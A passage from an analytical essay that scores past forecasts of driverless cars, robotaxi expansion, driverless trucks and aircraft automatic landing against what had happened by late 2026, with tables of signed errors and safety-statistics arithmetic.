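Musk's most accurate forecast was for the robotaxi launch in Austin in June 2025. He made it five months ahead and for one city, and Tesla could meet the date by putting a safety monitor in every car. The Optimus prototype also arrived on time, and it too was something the company could arrange to show.

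The dispute about driver assistance that Urmson raised in 2015 continues. *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Waymo called the plan to develop such a system into full self-driving a "false summit". Waymo is a competitor, and Tesla's approach has produced some driverless service. Tesla now runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, on software from the same family as its customers' system. But these taxis work in defined areas of a few cities, as Waymo's do. Nobody has yet shown that improving driver assistance leads to a car that can go anywhere without supervision.

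### Brad Templeton: 22 June 2026

Templeton, a software developer who advised Google's car project in its early years, was asked at a Wired event in London in 2013 when robotaxis would arrive there. He answered 22 June 2026. In *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars* (2026), he explains that he gave an exact day as a joke but really expected them around then. Shortly before that day, three companies were waiting for regulators' permission to start in London, including Waymo, which had announced in October 2025 that it would open there in 2026.

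His signed error is about zero for a company's readiness to deploy, but slightly positive for a paid service because the companies were still waiting for approval.

Templeton's horizon of 13 years was almost three times the median for company statements about private cars. He already knew how well Google's cars drove, so he was not basing his date on a demonstration or announcing a target. He must have allowed many years for companies to solve the remaining problems and reach a foreign city with crowded streets and left-hand traffic. Brooks and the engineer Steven Shladover, both well-known forecasters, were also cautious, mainly because of the obstacles to deployment.

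However, one successful forecast is weak evidence of skill. Someone who picked a year at random from the 2020s would have a one in ten chance of choosing 2026, and people were more likely to remember this forecast because it turned out well.

### John Quiggin's account of his error

Quiggin, an Australian economist, wrote enthusiastic blog posts about self-driving cars and later published *Getting it wrong on self-driving vehicles*, which gives three reasons for what went wrong.

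Quiggin had argued for years that information technology was advancing quickly while transport was not. When automated vehicles succeeded in desert trials, he concluded that advances in computing had finally reached transport, but the trials had solved "only the easiest part of the problem". Bar-Hillel had found the same mistake among translation researchers in 1958. Quiggin also admits to wishful thinking, because he had never liked driving and was approaching the age when many people have to stop. He also tends to defend a position tenaciously once he has taken it in public.

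One of his readers replied with a guess that the technology would be ready in 2025, then added three years for red tape and mass production, so that a whole country would approve driverless cars by 2028. Another reader expected private cars to come last, after buses, vans and trucks on short fixed routes. Private cars do seem likely to come last, but driverless taxis came before most of those other vehicles.

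Quiggin called his enthusiasm for driverless cars "massively premature". He was right about the car he wanted for his old age, but when he wrote that, Waymo was already carrying passengers around Phoenix without a driver.

### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo is by far the largest American operator. Herger's *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (2026) counted 13 metropolitan areas with its driverless service on 1 September 2026, after Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened. Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) counted 14 cities at the same time, and in October Sundar Pichai, head of Waymo's parent Alphabet, said 15. Counting is difficult partly because cities open in stages. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced that anyone could hail a car in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa from 14 October, months after the first invited riders used the service in San Antonio.

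In October 2026 Waymo said that it was completing more than 500,000 paid rides a week. Its cars drive about 50 million miles a quarter without a driver, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). That month it also added nearly 250 square miles of service in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

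California publishes the most detailed figures. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier. In the third quarter, its cars drove 47.9% of their miles without a rider, up from 41.1% in the second. Drivers for services such as Uber also drive many miles without passengers, about 39% of the total in a 2018 estimate by California's air regulator. Hubbard's possible explanations for Waymo's increase include a fleet that grew faster than demand, cars preparing for new areas, and a pause in motorway service that lasted more than two months. Empty miles cost money, partly because cars need remote assistance about once every 200 miles, with or without a rider.

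Waymo aimed to give a million rides a week by the end of 2026. At 500,000 rides a week, 4,000 cars give about 18 rides each per day. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the company wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, which would give a million rides a week at the same rate. The target therefore depended on Waymo doubling its fleet and keeping each car as busy as before. In California, however, its cars drove 18% more miles in the third quarter than in the second but gave 3% fewer rides. Waymo will almost certainly miss the target, since it has less than four weeks left and was giving about half the rides it needs at the last count.

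Waymo has missed a bigger target before. In March 2018 it announced that it would add up to 20,000 Jaguar cars to its fleet over the next few years, enough for about a million trips a day. DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reports that it now plans to have 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. If it succeeds, it will reach that fleet size about five years late, and at today's number of rides per vehicle it would provide around 360,000 rides a day instead of a million.

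### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

Tesla runs taxis without a supervisor on board in eight metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, and with a safety driver around San Francisco. 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, reports that these taxis had driven nearly 3.2 million kilometres (about 2 million miles) without a driver by the end of September. Waymo's cars drive that far in less than four days. In early December, Texas's register of automated vehicles listed 1,958 vehicles from Tesla and about 1,300 from Waymo, but it counts cars that are allowed to operate, whether or not they are carrying passengers.

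Over 1,200 of the registered Teslas are Cybercabs, two-seaters without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla has suggested that private buyers may get some by the end of 2026, but Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, points out that buyers could not use them. A Cybercab sold this way would technically be a privately owned driverless car, but not the kind that the forecast was about. Tesla has 1.74 million customers who pay for the version of its self-driving software that they must supervise.

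Zoox, which Amazon owns, also builds a vehicle without a steering wheel. Zoox opened its service to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, at first for free, and began charging in August 2026. In 2018, Stanford Magazine reported that Stephen Zoepf, who ran Stanford's centre for automotive research, had bet $500 for charity that no commercial driverless car would be able to take him from the Las Vegas Strip to the city's downtown by 27 May 2024. No company was offering the public such a ride by then, so Zoepf should have won. He told the magazine that the industry was 80 to 90% of the way to an automated commercial vehicle, but that the last 10% was "pretty hard". The same article said that there would be 10 million self-driving cars on the road in two years.

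In China, Baidu began charging for rides with nobody in the driver's seat or beside it in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, and reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in the autumn of 2025. Baidu had removed safety staff from its services across mainland China in early 2025, so it probably reached ten cities about a year before Waymo. Pony.ai ended 2025 with more than 1,100 robotaxis and aimed to have 3,000 by the end of 2026. WeRide, another Chinese company, has taken its driverless taxis to Abu Dhabi.

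Cruise, GM's robotaxi company, had promised a launch at scale by 2019 and began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. It stopped the service in late 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and GM disbanded Cruise in December 2024. Cruise's signed error for a first paid service is +3, which does not reflect that the service lasted little more than a year.

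### Driverless trucks

Many people expected driverless trucks before driverless cars, because motorways have no pedestrians and few junctions. In October 2016 a truck from Otto, which Uber had just bought, carried beer about 120 miles along a Colorado motorway. A professional driver rode in the sleeping berth, though Stanford Magazine later described the delivery as "without a human driver".

Regular driverless freight on public motorways took almost nine more years. Aurora told investors in 2021 that it would start in late 2023, but it began hauling loads between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025, a signed error of +2. Within weeks it put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, though that person does not drive. By January 2026 its trucks had covered 250,000 miles without a driver at the controls. Its competitor Kodiak had started a few months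 before Aurora, on private roads with hardly any other traffic in the oil fields of West Texas.

Other companies gave up. TuSimple sent a truck 80 miles through Arizona at night with nobody on board in December 2021, and later closed its American business. Waymo stopped work on trucks in 2023 to concentrate on taxis. A heavy truck at motorway speed needs much more distance to stop than a car, so its sensors must recognise hazards from further away, and a mistake does more damage. A long-distance truck also has to work at full speed from its first trip, whereas Waymo's taxis could start on slow city streets.

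### Signed errors for three milestones

The table scores the same forecasts against three events. In 2020, Waymo launched the first paid driverless taxi service open to the public, in Phoenix. In 2026, Waymo reached ten metropolitan areas. The third event has not happened yet, because nobody can buy a car that drives itself without supervision.

| Forecast | Date | First paid service | Ten cities | Privately owned cars |
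|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | 2017 | +3 | +9 | At least +9 |
| Intel, 2012 | 2022 | −2 | +4 | At least +4 |
| Urmson, 2014 | 2019 | +1 | +7 | At least +7 |
| Ford, 2015 | 2020 | 0 | +6 | At least +6 |
| Musk, 2015 | 2017 | +3 | +9 | At least +9 |
| Median study, if published in 2016 | 2022 | −2 | +4 | At least +4 |
| Renault-Nissan, 2017 | 2025 | −5 | +1 | At least +1 |
| Musk, 2019 | 2020 | 0 | +6 | At least +6 |

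The dates that the industry gave in the 2010s were good forecasts of the first paid driverless service. These forecasts were off by three years or less, except Renault-Nissan's, which was too cautious. Every forecast was too early for service in ten cities, most by four to nine years.

Ford and Renault-Nissan forecast a service in defined places, so the first column suits their forecasts. Google, Intel and, in 2015, Musk forecast driverless cars for ordinary buyers, and Urmson forecast them everywhere, so their errors are at least four to nine years and still growing. Musk's 2019 forecast was for a million taxis, which is much more than service in ten cities, so even +6 understates his error.

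In 2015, a Google car with no steering wheel or pedals carried a blind man, riding alone, through Austin. The first paid service began five years after that ride, and service reached a tenth city eleven years after it.

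## Driverless cars: the forecasts that stressed roads, rules and rare events

The cautious forecasts about driverless cars need checking as strictly as the dates companies predicted. The oldest assumed that a car could drive itself only on a road equipped to help it.

### The Automated Highway System

In 1991 the US Congress told the Department of Transportation to develop an automated highway and have a working road or test track by 1997. In 1994 the department formed the National Automated Highway System Consortium, whose nine core members included General Motors, Lockheed Martin, Carnegie Mellon University and PATH, a transport research programme at the University of California, Berkeley. The consortium had seven years to choose and test a design.

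Drivers would have entered a special lane, much like a carpool lane, and let the system steer, accelerate and brake until their exit. Lay, McHale and Stevens (1996), in *The United States Department of Transportation Status Report*, expected such a lane to carry two or three times as many vehicles as an ordinary one. An ordinary motorway lane carries up to 2,200 vehicles an hour, or one every 1.6 seconds, so tripling the flow leaves about half a second between them. People cannot react that fast, so the plan only worked if nobody in the lane was driving manually.

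Fifteen research teams studied automated highways in 1993 and 1994 and reported no "show stoppers". Lay and colleagues still devoted a chapter to unsolved problems, such as who would pay, how safe was safe enough, and how exits would handle so many cars. The target dates were ambitious. Government Technology reported a goal of public use by 2020, and The Independent reported that the consortium meant to have its system running by 2002. The 2002 date probably referred to a finished prototype.

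The demonstration took place on schedule in August 1997, when more than 3,500 people came to a four-day event in San Diego, according to Roads & Bridges' *Futurama Realized* (2000). According to Laser Focus World's *Cars drive themselves at automated highway demo*, the consortium showed seven kinds of automation on a 7.5-mile track, including a line of cars that followed magnets in the road and a Houston bus that drove itself. Bishop, who managed the research for the federal government, called it "a remarkable achievement" in *First International Workshop on Vehicle-Highway Automation* (1997). Four months later, the government announced that it would stop funding the consortium.

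In the Transportation Research Board's *National Automated Highway System Research Program* (1998), a review committee agreed with that decision. It thought seven years was far too short, and that the consortium could not both promote automated highways and judge them objectively. The consortium's own research had pointed to dedicated lanes, but state and local officials doubted they could pay for such lanes or defend them politically. Planners feared the extra traffic would add to pollution and sprawl, and carmakers and insurers worried about lawsuits.

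The plan also had a sequencing problem, because few people would buy an equipped car before there were lanes for it, and few states would set aside a lane before many people had such cars. A successful demonstration could not solve this, because it showed only what the machines could do.

Nobody built the lanes, so the forecast of public use by 2020 has a signed error of at least +6 years. If the forecast only requires members of the public to ride on motorways in cars that drive themselves, the error is +5 years, because Waymo began offering such rides in November 2025. But Waymo's cars share ordinary lanes with human drivers at ordinary following distances, so they don't add capacity, which was a main reason for automating highways.

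### Shladover's list

Steven Shladover, an engineer who helped found PATH, gave a much more cautious forecast in June 2016, in Scientific American's *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like*. He put cars that can drive everywhere at 2075. He had previously said they would not be feasible until after 2040, but he chose a later date partly because people began quoting him as saying they would arrive in 2040. He did not derive the 2075 date from any trend.

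He also listed what he expected much sooner.

| Forecast, 2016 | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars park themselves in specially equipped garages | Within ten years | One garage at Stuttgart airport, for some Mercedes models, since 2022 |
| Slow shuttles without drivers on campuses and in pedestrian zones | Within ten years | Many trials, mostly with an attendant on board |
| More automation for buses and trucks on separate lanes | "Soon" | Driverless trucks run on ordinary motorways instead |
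| Driverless trucks follow a truck with a driver | "Eventually" | No regular service in the United States |
| Private cars drive themselves on selected stretches of motorway | Within ten years | None on sale at Level 4 |
| Cars that drive everywhere | 2075 | Not yet due |

Only the first forecast came true, and only barely. Shuttles disappointed, and Navya, a leading French maker, went into receivership in 2023. Truck platoons, in which vehicles follow each other closely to save fuel, also failed. Daimler dropped the idea in 2019 after finding in tests that the savings were too small.

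Shladover's forecast missed the most important development, the spread of driverless taxis on ordinary city streets. He expected driverless vehicles first in places that keep out fast traffic or pedestrians, and he thought private cars on motorways would be their most common use. He had assumed that an automated car had to be affordable for ordinary buyers, which ruled out the costly backup systems used in airliners. Affordability to ordinary buyers matters less for a taxi.

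He also wrongly feared that machine learning would make two identical cars behave differently after a year of driving, because each would have learned different things. Companies avoided this by training the software centrally and giving every car the same version.

His doubts about Level 3 held up better. He argued that regaining the attention of a driver who has dozed off is so hard that Level 3 might never exist outside traffic jams. Mercedes eventually sold a version in Germany for speeds up to 95 km/h, but has since dropped it from the S-Class.

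Jarrett Walker, a public transport consultant, used Shladover's article to argue that buses on fixed routes would be much easier to automate than cars. In Human Transit's *Are Fully Driverless Vehicles Coming Soon?*, he also wrote that driverless taxis would need Level 5. Waymo's Level 4 taxis have disproved the claim about taxis, and the claim about buses has not helped to predict which vehicles would be automated first. A bus driver's wage is shared among dozens of passengers, so removing the driver saves less per trip than it does in a taxi. In 2016, one of Walker's readers came closer to what happened, replying that making small automated cars work within a single city, such as San Francisco, would not be much harder than automating a bus route.

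### Brooks's 2018 table

When Brooks made his 2018 forecasts, several companies were promising driverless cars by 2020 or 2021. Nearly all his forecasts about cars take the form "no earlier than" a given date. The table counts taxis with remote assistance as driverless, though Brooks does not always do so.

| Forecast | Not before | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A motorway lane only for driverless cars | 2021 | None in the United States | Right, but no sign of one |
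| Taxis with fixed stops in a major US city | 2021 | Waymo, in and around Phoenix, October 2020 | Wrong by about three months |
| Delivery vehicles in a small part of a major US city | 2023 | Nuro's pizza trial in Houston, 2021 | Right, unless trials count |
| Taxis in ten major US cities | 2025 | Waymo, 2026 | Right |
| A ban on human drivers in part of a major city | 2027 | None | Right |
| Taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo in about 15 metropolitan areas | Probably right |
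| Taxis with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off | 2032 | Waymo in San Francisco, 2024 | Wrong by eight years |

The forecasts about lanes and bans deserve little credit. Brooks was right that lanes and bans would not come early, but he expected them to come, and he wrote that the ban would be "the starting point for a turning of the tide". Driverless taxis have since spread without one. The closest thing to the lane he forecast is a short stretch of motorway near Detroit that the state of Michigan and a company called Cavnue have equipped to communicate with cars, but ordinary drivers use it too. Brooks now says that no city, except perhaps Singapore, has given any thought to a ban.

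The 50-city forecast is less safe than Brooks thinks. In mid-2026 he marked it as correct 18 months early, reasoning that Waymo would double from five cities to ten during the year and could not then quintuple in 2027. But Compton counted 14 cities by September, so Waymo now needs to multiply its total by a little over three, about what it did in 2026. A metropolitan area can also contain several of the 100 biggest cities, as Phoenix's does with Mesa, Chandler and Scottsdale. Still, opening 35 areas in one year would be more than three times as many as Waymo has opened in any year, and Brooks has not heard of any plan to try.

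People also called Brooks a pessimist for saying that electric cars would not reach 30% of US car sales before 2027. In 2025, electric cars made up less than 8.5% of sales.

### Remote assistance and the 2032 forecast

Whether Brooks was wrong about the last forecast in the table depends on the people who help the cars from a distance. He counts three groups of human helpers at Waymo. Customer agents talk to passengers who call from the car. Remote assistance staff handle requests from the cars. Gig workers find jobs through the Honk app and earn about $20 for a task such as shutting a door a passenger left open.

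When the software cannot decide what to do, the car usually slows or stops and sends camera images to a remote worker. The worker confirms what the images show, such as a traffic light without power, or indicates where the car should go. The software then steers and brakes, and continues to watch for other road users. This arrangement suits an unreliable mobile network because a worker who steered the car directly would be reacting to outdated images. Shladover thought that a delay of even a tenth of a second could be dangerous in traffic.

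In November 2025, Brooks probably saw a case of this outside his house, on a steep, narrow street in San Francisco. An empty Waymo coming downhill tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out of the back, and each time Brooks stood in the car's way. The car waited, turned partly uphill, stopped for a few seconds and then drove off. Brooks infers that a remote worker told it where to turn.

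Brooks wrote in January 2025 that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had forecast, eight years before the date he gave. He has not conceded that his forecast was wrong, because the service has "humans in the loop" and companies had promised cars that drove themselves. He also notes that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house. He applies the same standard to the optimists, listing 18 executives' forecasts with dates up to 2025 and marking every one as a failure.

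The counterargument is that Brooks has changed his definition. His 2018 forecast does not mention remote staff, and his comment beside it describes the service as the kind Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis already offered. SAE's definitions also distinguish remote assistance from remote driving, and allow a Level 4 car to receive advice as long as nobody outside has to drive it. In mid-2026 Brooks agreed to count taxis with remote staff towards his 50-city forecast, where counting them did not make him wrong, but the same rule makes his 2032 forecast wrong.

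It is fairer to score a forecast about what passengers can do as eight years too pessimistic. Brooks's objection matters more for forecasts of costs or jobs, because he expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether driverless taxis make money. He wrote that cars were believed to need help every few miles. The later figure of about once every 200 miles is much better for Waymo. At that rate, a car that drives 140 miles a day would need help about twice every three days.

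### The power cut of 20 December 2025

A company can use an average of one request every 200 miles to work out how many people it needs on a normal day, but not how many it needs when thousands of cars meet the same problem at once.

The power cut in San Francisco started small late on a Saturday morning and had spread across large parts of the city by nightfall. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests at dark traffic signals as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

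This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, and requests arrived faster than workers could answer them. More cars pulled up behind the waiting ones, on streets that the power cut had already slowed. City officials asked residents to stay off the roads. When Waymo paused its service, it told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves so they would not block emergency vehicles.

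A rough calculation shows why the staff could not keep up. If 1,000 cars each drive 140 miles a day and send one request every 200 miles, they send 700 requests a day. At 30 seconds per answer, that is about six hours of work spread over the whole day. A few workers can serve a large fleet on an ordinary day because cars run into trouble independently. If a power cut makes every car send a request every ten minutes, 100 requests arrive each minute and 50 people must answer them at the same time. An earthquake or a flood would likewise make many cars need help at once, and Brooks points out that an earthquake could also knock out the mobile network and keep the gig workers at home.

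Waymo's main remedy was to give the software information about power cuts so that the cars would cross dark traffic signals with fewer confirmations. Brooks sees this as removing a safety check because the company could not staff it. That is a fair worry, but thousands of successful crossings are some evidence that the software no longer needed so much checking. His other complaint is harder to answer. Waymo said it had trained more than 25,000 police officers, firefighters and other first responders to deal with its cars, and would expand the training, but in a disaster those people will have other work to do.

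### Permits and recalls

No US agency tests and approves driving software before companies put it on the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards for vehicles, and manufacturers certify their own compliance. A car without a steering wheel may need an exemption. Otherwise the agency mostly acts once vehicles are in use, by investigating crashes and pressing companies to recall vehicles. States decide who may operate on their roads, and Agrawal and colleagues found that state laws differ widely. Michigan, for example, required special licence plates for automated vehicles, but Virginia did not.

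Two agencies regulate robotaxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants permits first for testing with a safety driver, then for testing without one, and finally for deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*, reports that in August 2026 the commission let Waymo expand around San Francisco and Los Angeles and start in Sacramento and San Diego. According to Aere (2026), in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch in San Diego*, this was the last approval Waymo needed in San Diego, and the company began opening its service there within three weeks. The DMV had cleared it to drive in the city the previous November, so the second approval added about nine months.

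States can also withdraw permission quickly. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a car with a human driver knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is usually sensible after a collision, but the software had not recognised that she was under the car. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless service everywhere two days later. Waymo operated in the same city under the same agencies and kept its permits, so the rules alone did not end Cruise's service.

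Waymo took its cars off motorways in May 2026 on its own initiative, before the federal recall. Curry (2026) reports in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* that the cars had made 13 mistakes at construction zones around Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May. In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs that closed a ramp, according to company filings quoted in Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* In some cases near San Francisco, the software prioritized avoiding other hazards and took the cars into lanes where crews were working. Remote help does not always prevent such trouble. SFist (2026) reports that a video posted by one rider showed that a remote operator had taken over the car before the frightening part of the ride began.

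Waymo says its cars pass safely through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, 13 mistakes in two months is about one in 47,000. But that count includes city streets, so the error rate on motorways must have been higher, and at motorway speed a single mistake can kill. *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the company also stopped service in Atlanta, Dallas and Houston that week because of floods.

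The recall was Waymo's sixth, and earlier ones dealt with flooded roads and stopped school buses. Waymo fixed the nearly 4,000 cars with a software update, so none had to go to a garage. The update improved how the cars recognise scenes and choose routes, according to Newsradio WOOD's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026). The cars began returning to motorways on 29 July, after about ten weeks (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*).

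### Proof of safety by miles driven

Another obstacle Shladover named is that people rarely have serious crashes. Using US figures for 2011, he calculated one fatal crash for every 3.3 million hours of driving and one injury crash for every 64,000 hours. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about one fatal crash every 100 million miles and one injury crash every 1.9 million. He concluded that testers would have to drive hundreds of millions or even billions of miles to show that an automated car was safe.

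The arithmetic is simple if crashes happen independently. For a car exactly as safe as a human driver:

chance of no fatal crash in n miles = e^(−n ÷ 100 million)

If driverless cars had fatal crashes as often as human drivers, the chance of seeing none would be 37% after 100 million miles and 5% after 300 million. A company whose cars have driven 300 million miles without a fatal crash can say with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as people. With one fatal crash, it needs about 475 million miles. The table compares 100 test cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, with Waymo's fleet in late 2026, which drove about 50 million miles a quarter.

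| Claim, with 95% confidence | Miles | 100 test cars | Waymo's fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more injury crashes than people, after none at all | 6 million | 3 months | 11 days |
| No more fatal crashes than people, after none at all | 300 million | 14 years | 18 months |
| No more fatal crashes than people, after one | 475 million | 22 years | 2.4 years |
| Fewer fatal crashes than people, if the true rate is 20% lower | 6.8 billion | 310 years | 34 years |

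The last row is for a 50% chance of proving the claim. In 6.8 billion miles, human drivers would have about 68 fatal crashes and the automated cars about 54. A smaller sample could easily produce such a gap by luck.

A test fleet could therefore never drive enough miles before deployment to prove its safety on fatal crashes; only a large deployed fleet can. The problem is worse than the table shows because companies keep changing the software, and miles driven by last year's version are not certain evidence about this year's. Human crash rates also include drunk drivers, snow and country roads, so a taxi that works in sunny suburbs should be compared with people who drive in the same places.

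No US regulator required this proof. Companies started with few cars on easy streets, then used less serious crashes, which happen often enough to count, as early evidence. In 2025 Waymo's researchers estimated that, over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had in the same areas. This is good evidence, although it comes from the company and rests on very few crashes. Cars with a good average can still handle one situation badly, and a year later Waymo's were driving into motorway construction zones.

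### Delayed or bypassed

The cautious forecasters named several obstacles. Their effects can be separated by looking at each obstacle in places where the others were absent or small. An obstacle delayed deployment only if it still held companies back in those places.

| Obstacle | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Special lanes and equipped roads | Bypassed | Sensors and detailed maps let the cars use ordinary lanes |
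| Cost of sensors and backup systems | Mostly bypassed for taxis; still an obstacle for private cars | Taxis earn money for much of the day |
| Lawsuits over who was at fault | Mostly bypassed | One company often runs both the software and the fleet, so responsibility is clearer than between a road owner and a carmaker |
| Proof of safety before deployment | Bypassed | Regulators accepted gradual expansion instead |
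| Permits | Months of delay in some states | The second approval in San Diego took about nine months |
| Rare events | Years of delay, and continuing | Slow expansion even where permits were easy |

Permits influenced which cities got driverless cars first, but they cannot explain most of the waits in Arizona and Texas, which give the clearest evidence on the question. Arizona welcomed driverless cars early, and Waymo began testing there without anyone in the driver's seat in late 2017, but it took three more years to open the service to the public. Texas passed its permissive law in 2017, and Waymo's public service in Austin began in 2025. During these waits, the companies were still finding situations that their cars could not handle.

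New software could correct the motorway mistakes, while the power cut showed that there were too few staff and that a cautious rule no longer suited a fleet of that size. Both problems appeared only after deployment, so no demonstration could have revealed them, and a forecaster could only have allowed time for surprises in general.

Snow is one difficulty forecasters can foresee. In January 2026 Brooks noted that Waymo had not said when it might operate in cities with heavy snow. By September Waymo had opened in Denver, which normally gets several feet of snow a year and is now having its first winter with a public driverless service.

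## Aviation: automatic landing, smaller crews and delivery drones

A regulator must certify an aircraft's design before it carries paying passengers, and the airline needs further approval for how it flies. Driving software in the United States needs no such certification. Regulators date their aviation decisions, so the wait between a working machine and permission to use it is easier to measure in aviation than on the road.

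### Automatic landing reaches the airlines

An aircraft first landed itself in August 1937, in Ohio, with equipment that Captain Carl Crane of the US Army had developed. Airlines wanted automatic landing mainly for fog, where pilots could not rescue a bad landing, and that made it much harder to approve. Hawker Siddeley designed its Trident, a British jet, for automatic landing from the start. *The first autoland in commercial service?*, a thread on a pilots' forum, reports that the Trident had made fully automatic landings by March 1964.

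Britain's Air Registration Board approved a more limited system, Autoflare, on 3 June 1965. A week later, eighty passengers on a British European Airways flight to Heathrow were the first to experience an Autoflare landing in scheduled service, according to *Ear-to-ground* (1965), a note in an engineering journal. The system controlled the flare, in which the aircraft raises its nose just before touchdown to slow its descent, while a pilot kept the aircraft lined up with the runway. The landing took place in fair weather.

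MiGFlug's *Hawker Siddeley Trident* dates the first blind landing in scheduled service to 4 November 1966. That is hard to reconcile with the forum's account that French regulators gave the world's first approval for landings in very low visibility to another jet, the Caravelle, on 2 March 1967. The 1966 landing was probably a trial. Going by the French dates, three years passed between the Trident's first automatic landings and permission to use such a system in fog.

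To land automatically in fog, an airline needs an approved aircraft, runway and crew. European rules allow an average of no more than one landing in a million to touch down less than 60 metres past the start of the runway. The same limit applies to touching down more than 823 metres past that point, or with the outer wheels more than 21 metres from the centreline, which is 1.5 metres from the edge of a standard runway. Manufacturers simulate millions of landings and check the simulation against a much smaller number of real ones.

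The runway needs an instrument landing system, which marks the centreline with one radio beam and the descent path with another. For landings in fog, the transmitters need backup power, and controllers must keep vehicles and other aircraft out of areas where their metal could bend the beams. Pilots train for these landings in a simulator and must know when to abandon one. An airline cannot use any of these approvals unless it has them all.

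### Certification by failure probability

In the early 1960s the Air Registration Board decided that automatic landing should cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings, about a tenth of the rate for pilots at the time. Airliners carry more than one autopilot because of this limit.

Suppose an autopilot fails once every 1,000 hours, and any failure in the last 30 seconds before a landing in fog is fatal. The risk per landing is:

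30 seconds ÷ 1,000 hours = 1 in 120,000

The chance that a single autopilot breaks down in a given half minute is 1 in 120,000, which is 83 times the limit. With two autopilots, the system can detect that they disagree but not which one is wrong, so it can only hand the aircraft back to the pilots. With three, it can disconnect the one that disagrees and continue the landing. The landing then fails only if two of the three break down in the same half minute, which has a probability of 3 × (1 ÷ 120,000)², or about one in five billion.

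This calculation assumes that the autopilots fail independently. The failure of a shared power supply or an error in shared software could disable all three at once, so engineers spend much of their effort looking for common causes of failure. Aircraft can also meet the limit in other ways. The Caravelle had a single autopilot, and the forum attributes its approval partly to its gentle handling near the ground.

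Regulators now apply a general version of the limit to large aircraft. They reasoned that serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it and divided the risk among them, so each may happen no more than once in a billion flight hours.

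One aircraft would need to fly for 114,000 years to reach a billion hours. Manufacturers instead combine the known failure rates of parts, as in the autopilot example, and so avoid the impossible test mileage that Shladover calculated for cars. This method works less well for software, because a programming error has no known failure rate. Regulators therefore examine how engineers wrote and tested the code. That is difficult with systems that learn from data, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) schedules its first general guidance on trustworthy AI for 2027 in its *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026).

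### Why pilots still land by hand

Airline pilots let the autopilot land only about one flight in a hundred. The autopilot follows radio beams to the runway, and nearby aircraft can disturb them. In clear weather, controllers do not usually keep the areas around the beams empty, because aircraft would have to land further apart and the airport would handle fewer of them. In November 2011 the crew of a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 used automatic landing at Munich without this protection. An aircraft taking off ahead disturbed the signal, and the 777 veered off the runway, though nobody was hurt.

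Many runways also lack suitable equipment, crosswind limits are stricter for autopilots than for pilots, and pilots need to practise landing by hand. More than sixty years after the first airliner landed itself, automatic landing is routine in fog but has never been used for most landings. The main reason is now that a pilot can do the same job in good weather at no extra cost, rather than any shortfall in the technology's capability or certification.

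### Emergency landing in small aircraft

Garmin, an American maker of navigation equipment, won approval in 2020 for Autoland, a system that lands a small aircraft when its pilot cannot. The system chooses an airport, radios its actions to air traffic controllers in a synthetic voice, lands by satellite navigation and stops on the runway. Passengers can start it with a button. It also starts by itself in some cases, such as a long emergency descent after a loss of cabin pressure, according to The Air Current.

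Garmin's Autoland had its first real use on 20 December 2025, when a King Air B200 on its way from Aspen landed near Denver after a pressurisation problem. AIN's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* (2025) reports that two pilots were on board and neither was incapacitated. They left the system in control. The landing showed that Autoland works in a real emergency, but it did not test the case Garmin designed it for, in which the pilot is incapacitated. King Air Magazine reports that the aircraft was built in 1984 and fitted with Autoland in February 2025.

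One use of Garmin Autoland in more than five years is about what should be expected. Fliegerfaust's *Garmin Autoland system*, citing FlightGlobal, reports roughly 1,700 equipped aircraft. If each flies 300 hours a year and a pilot collapses once in a million flight hours, the system would be needed about once every two years.

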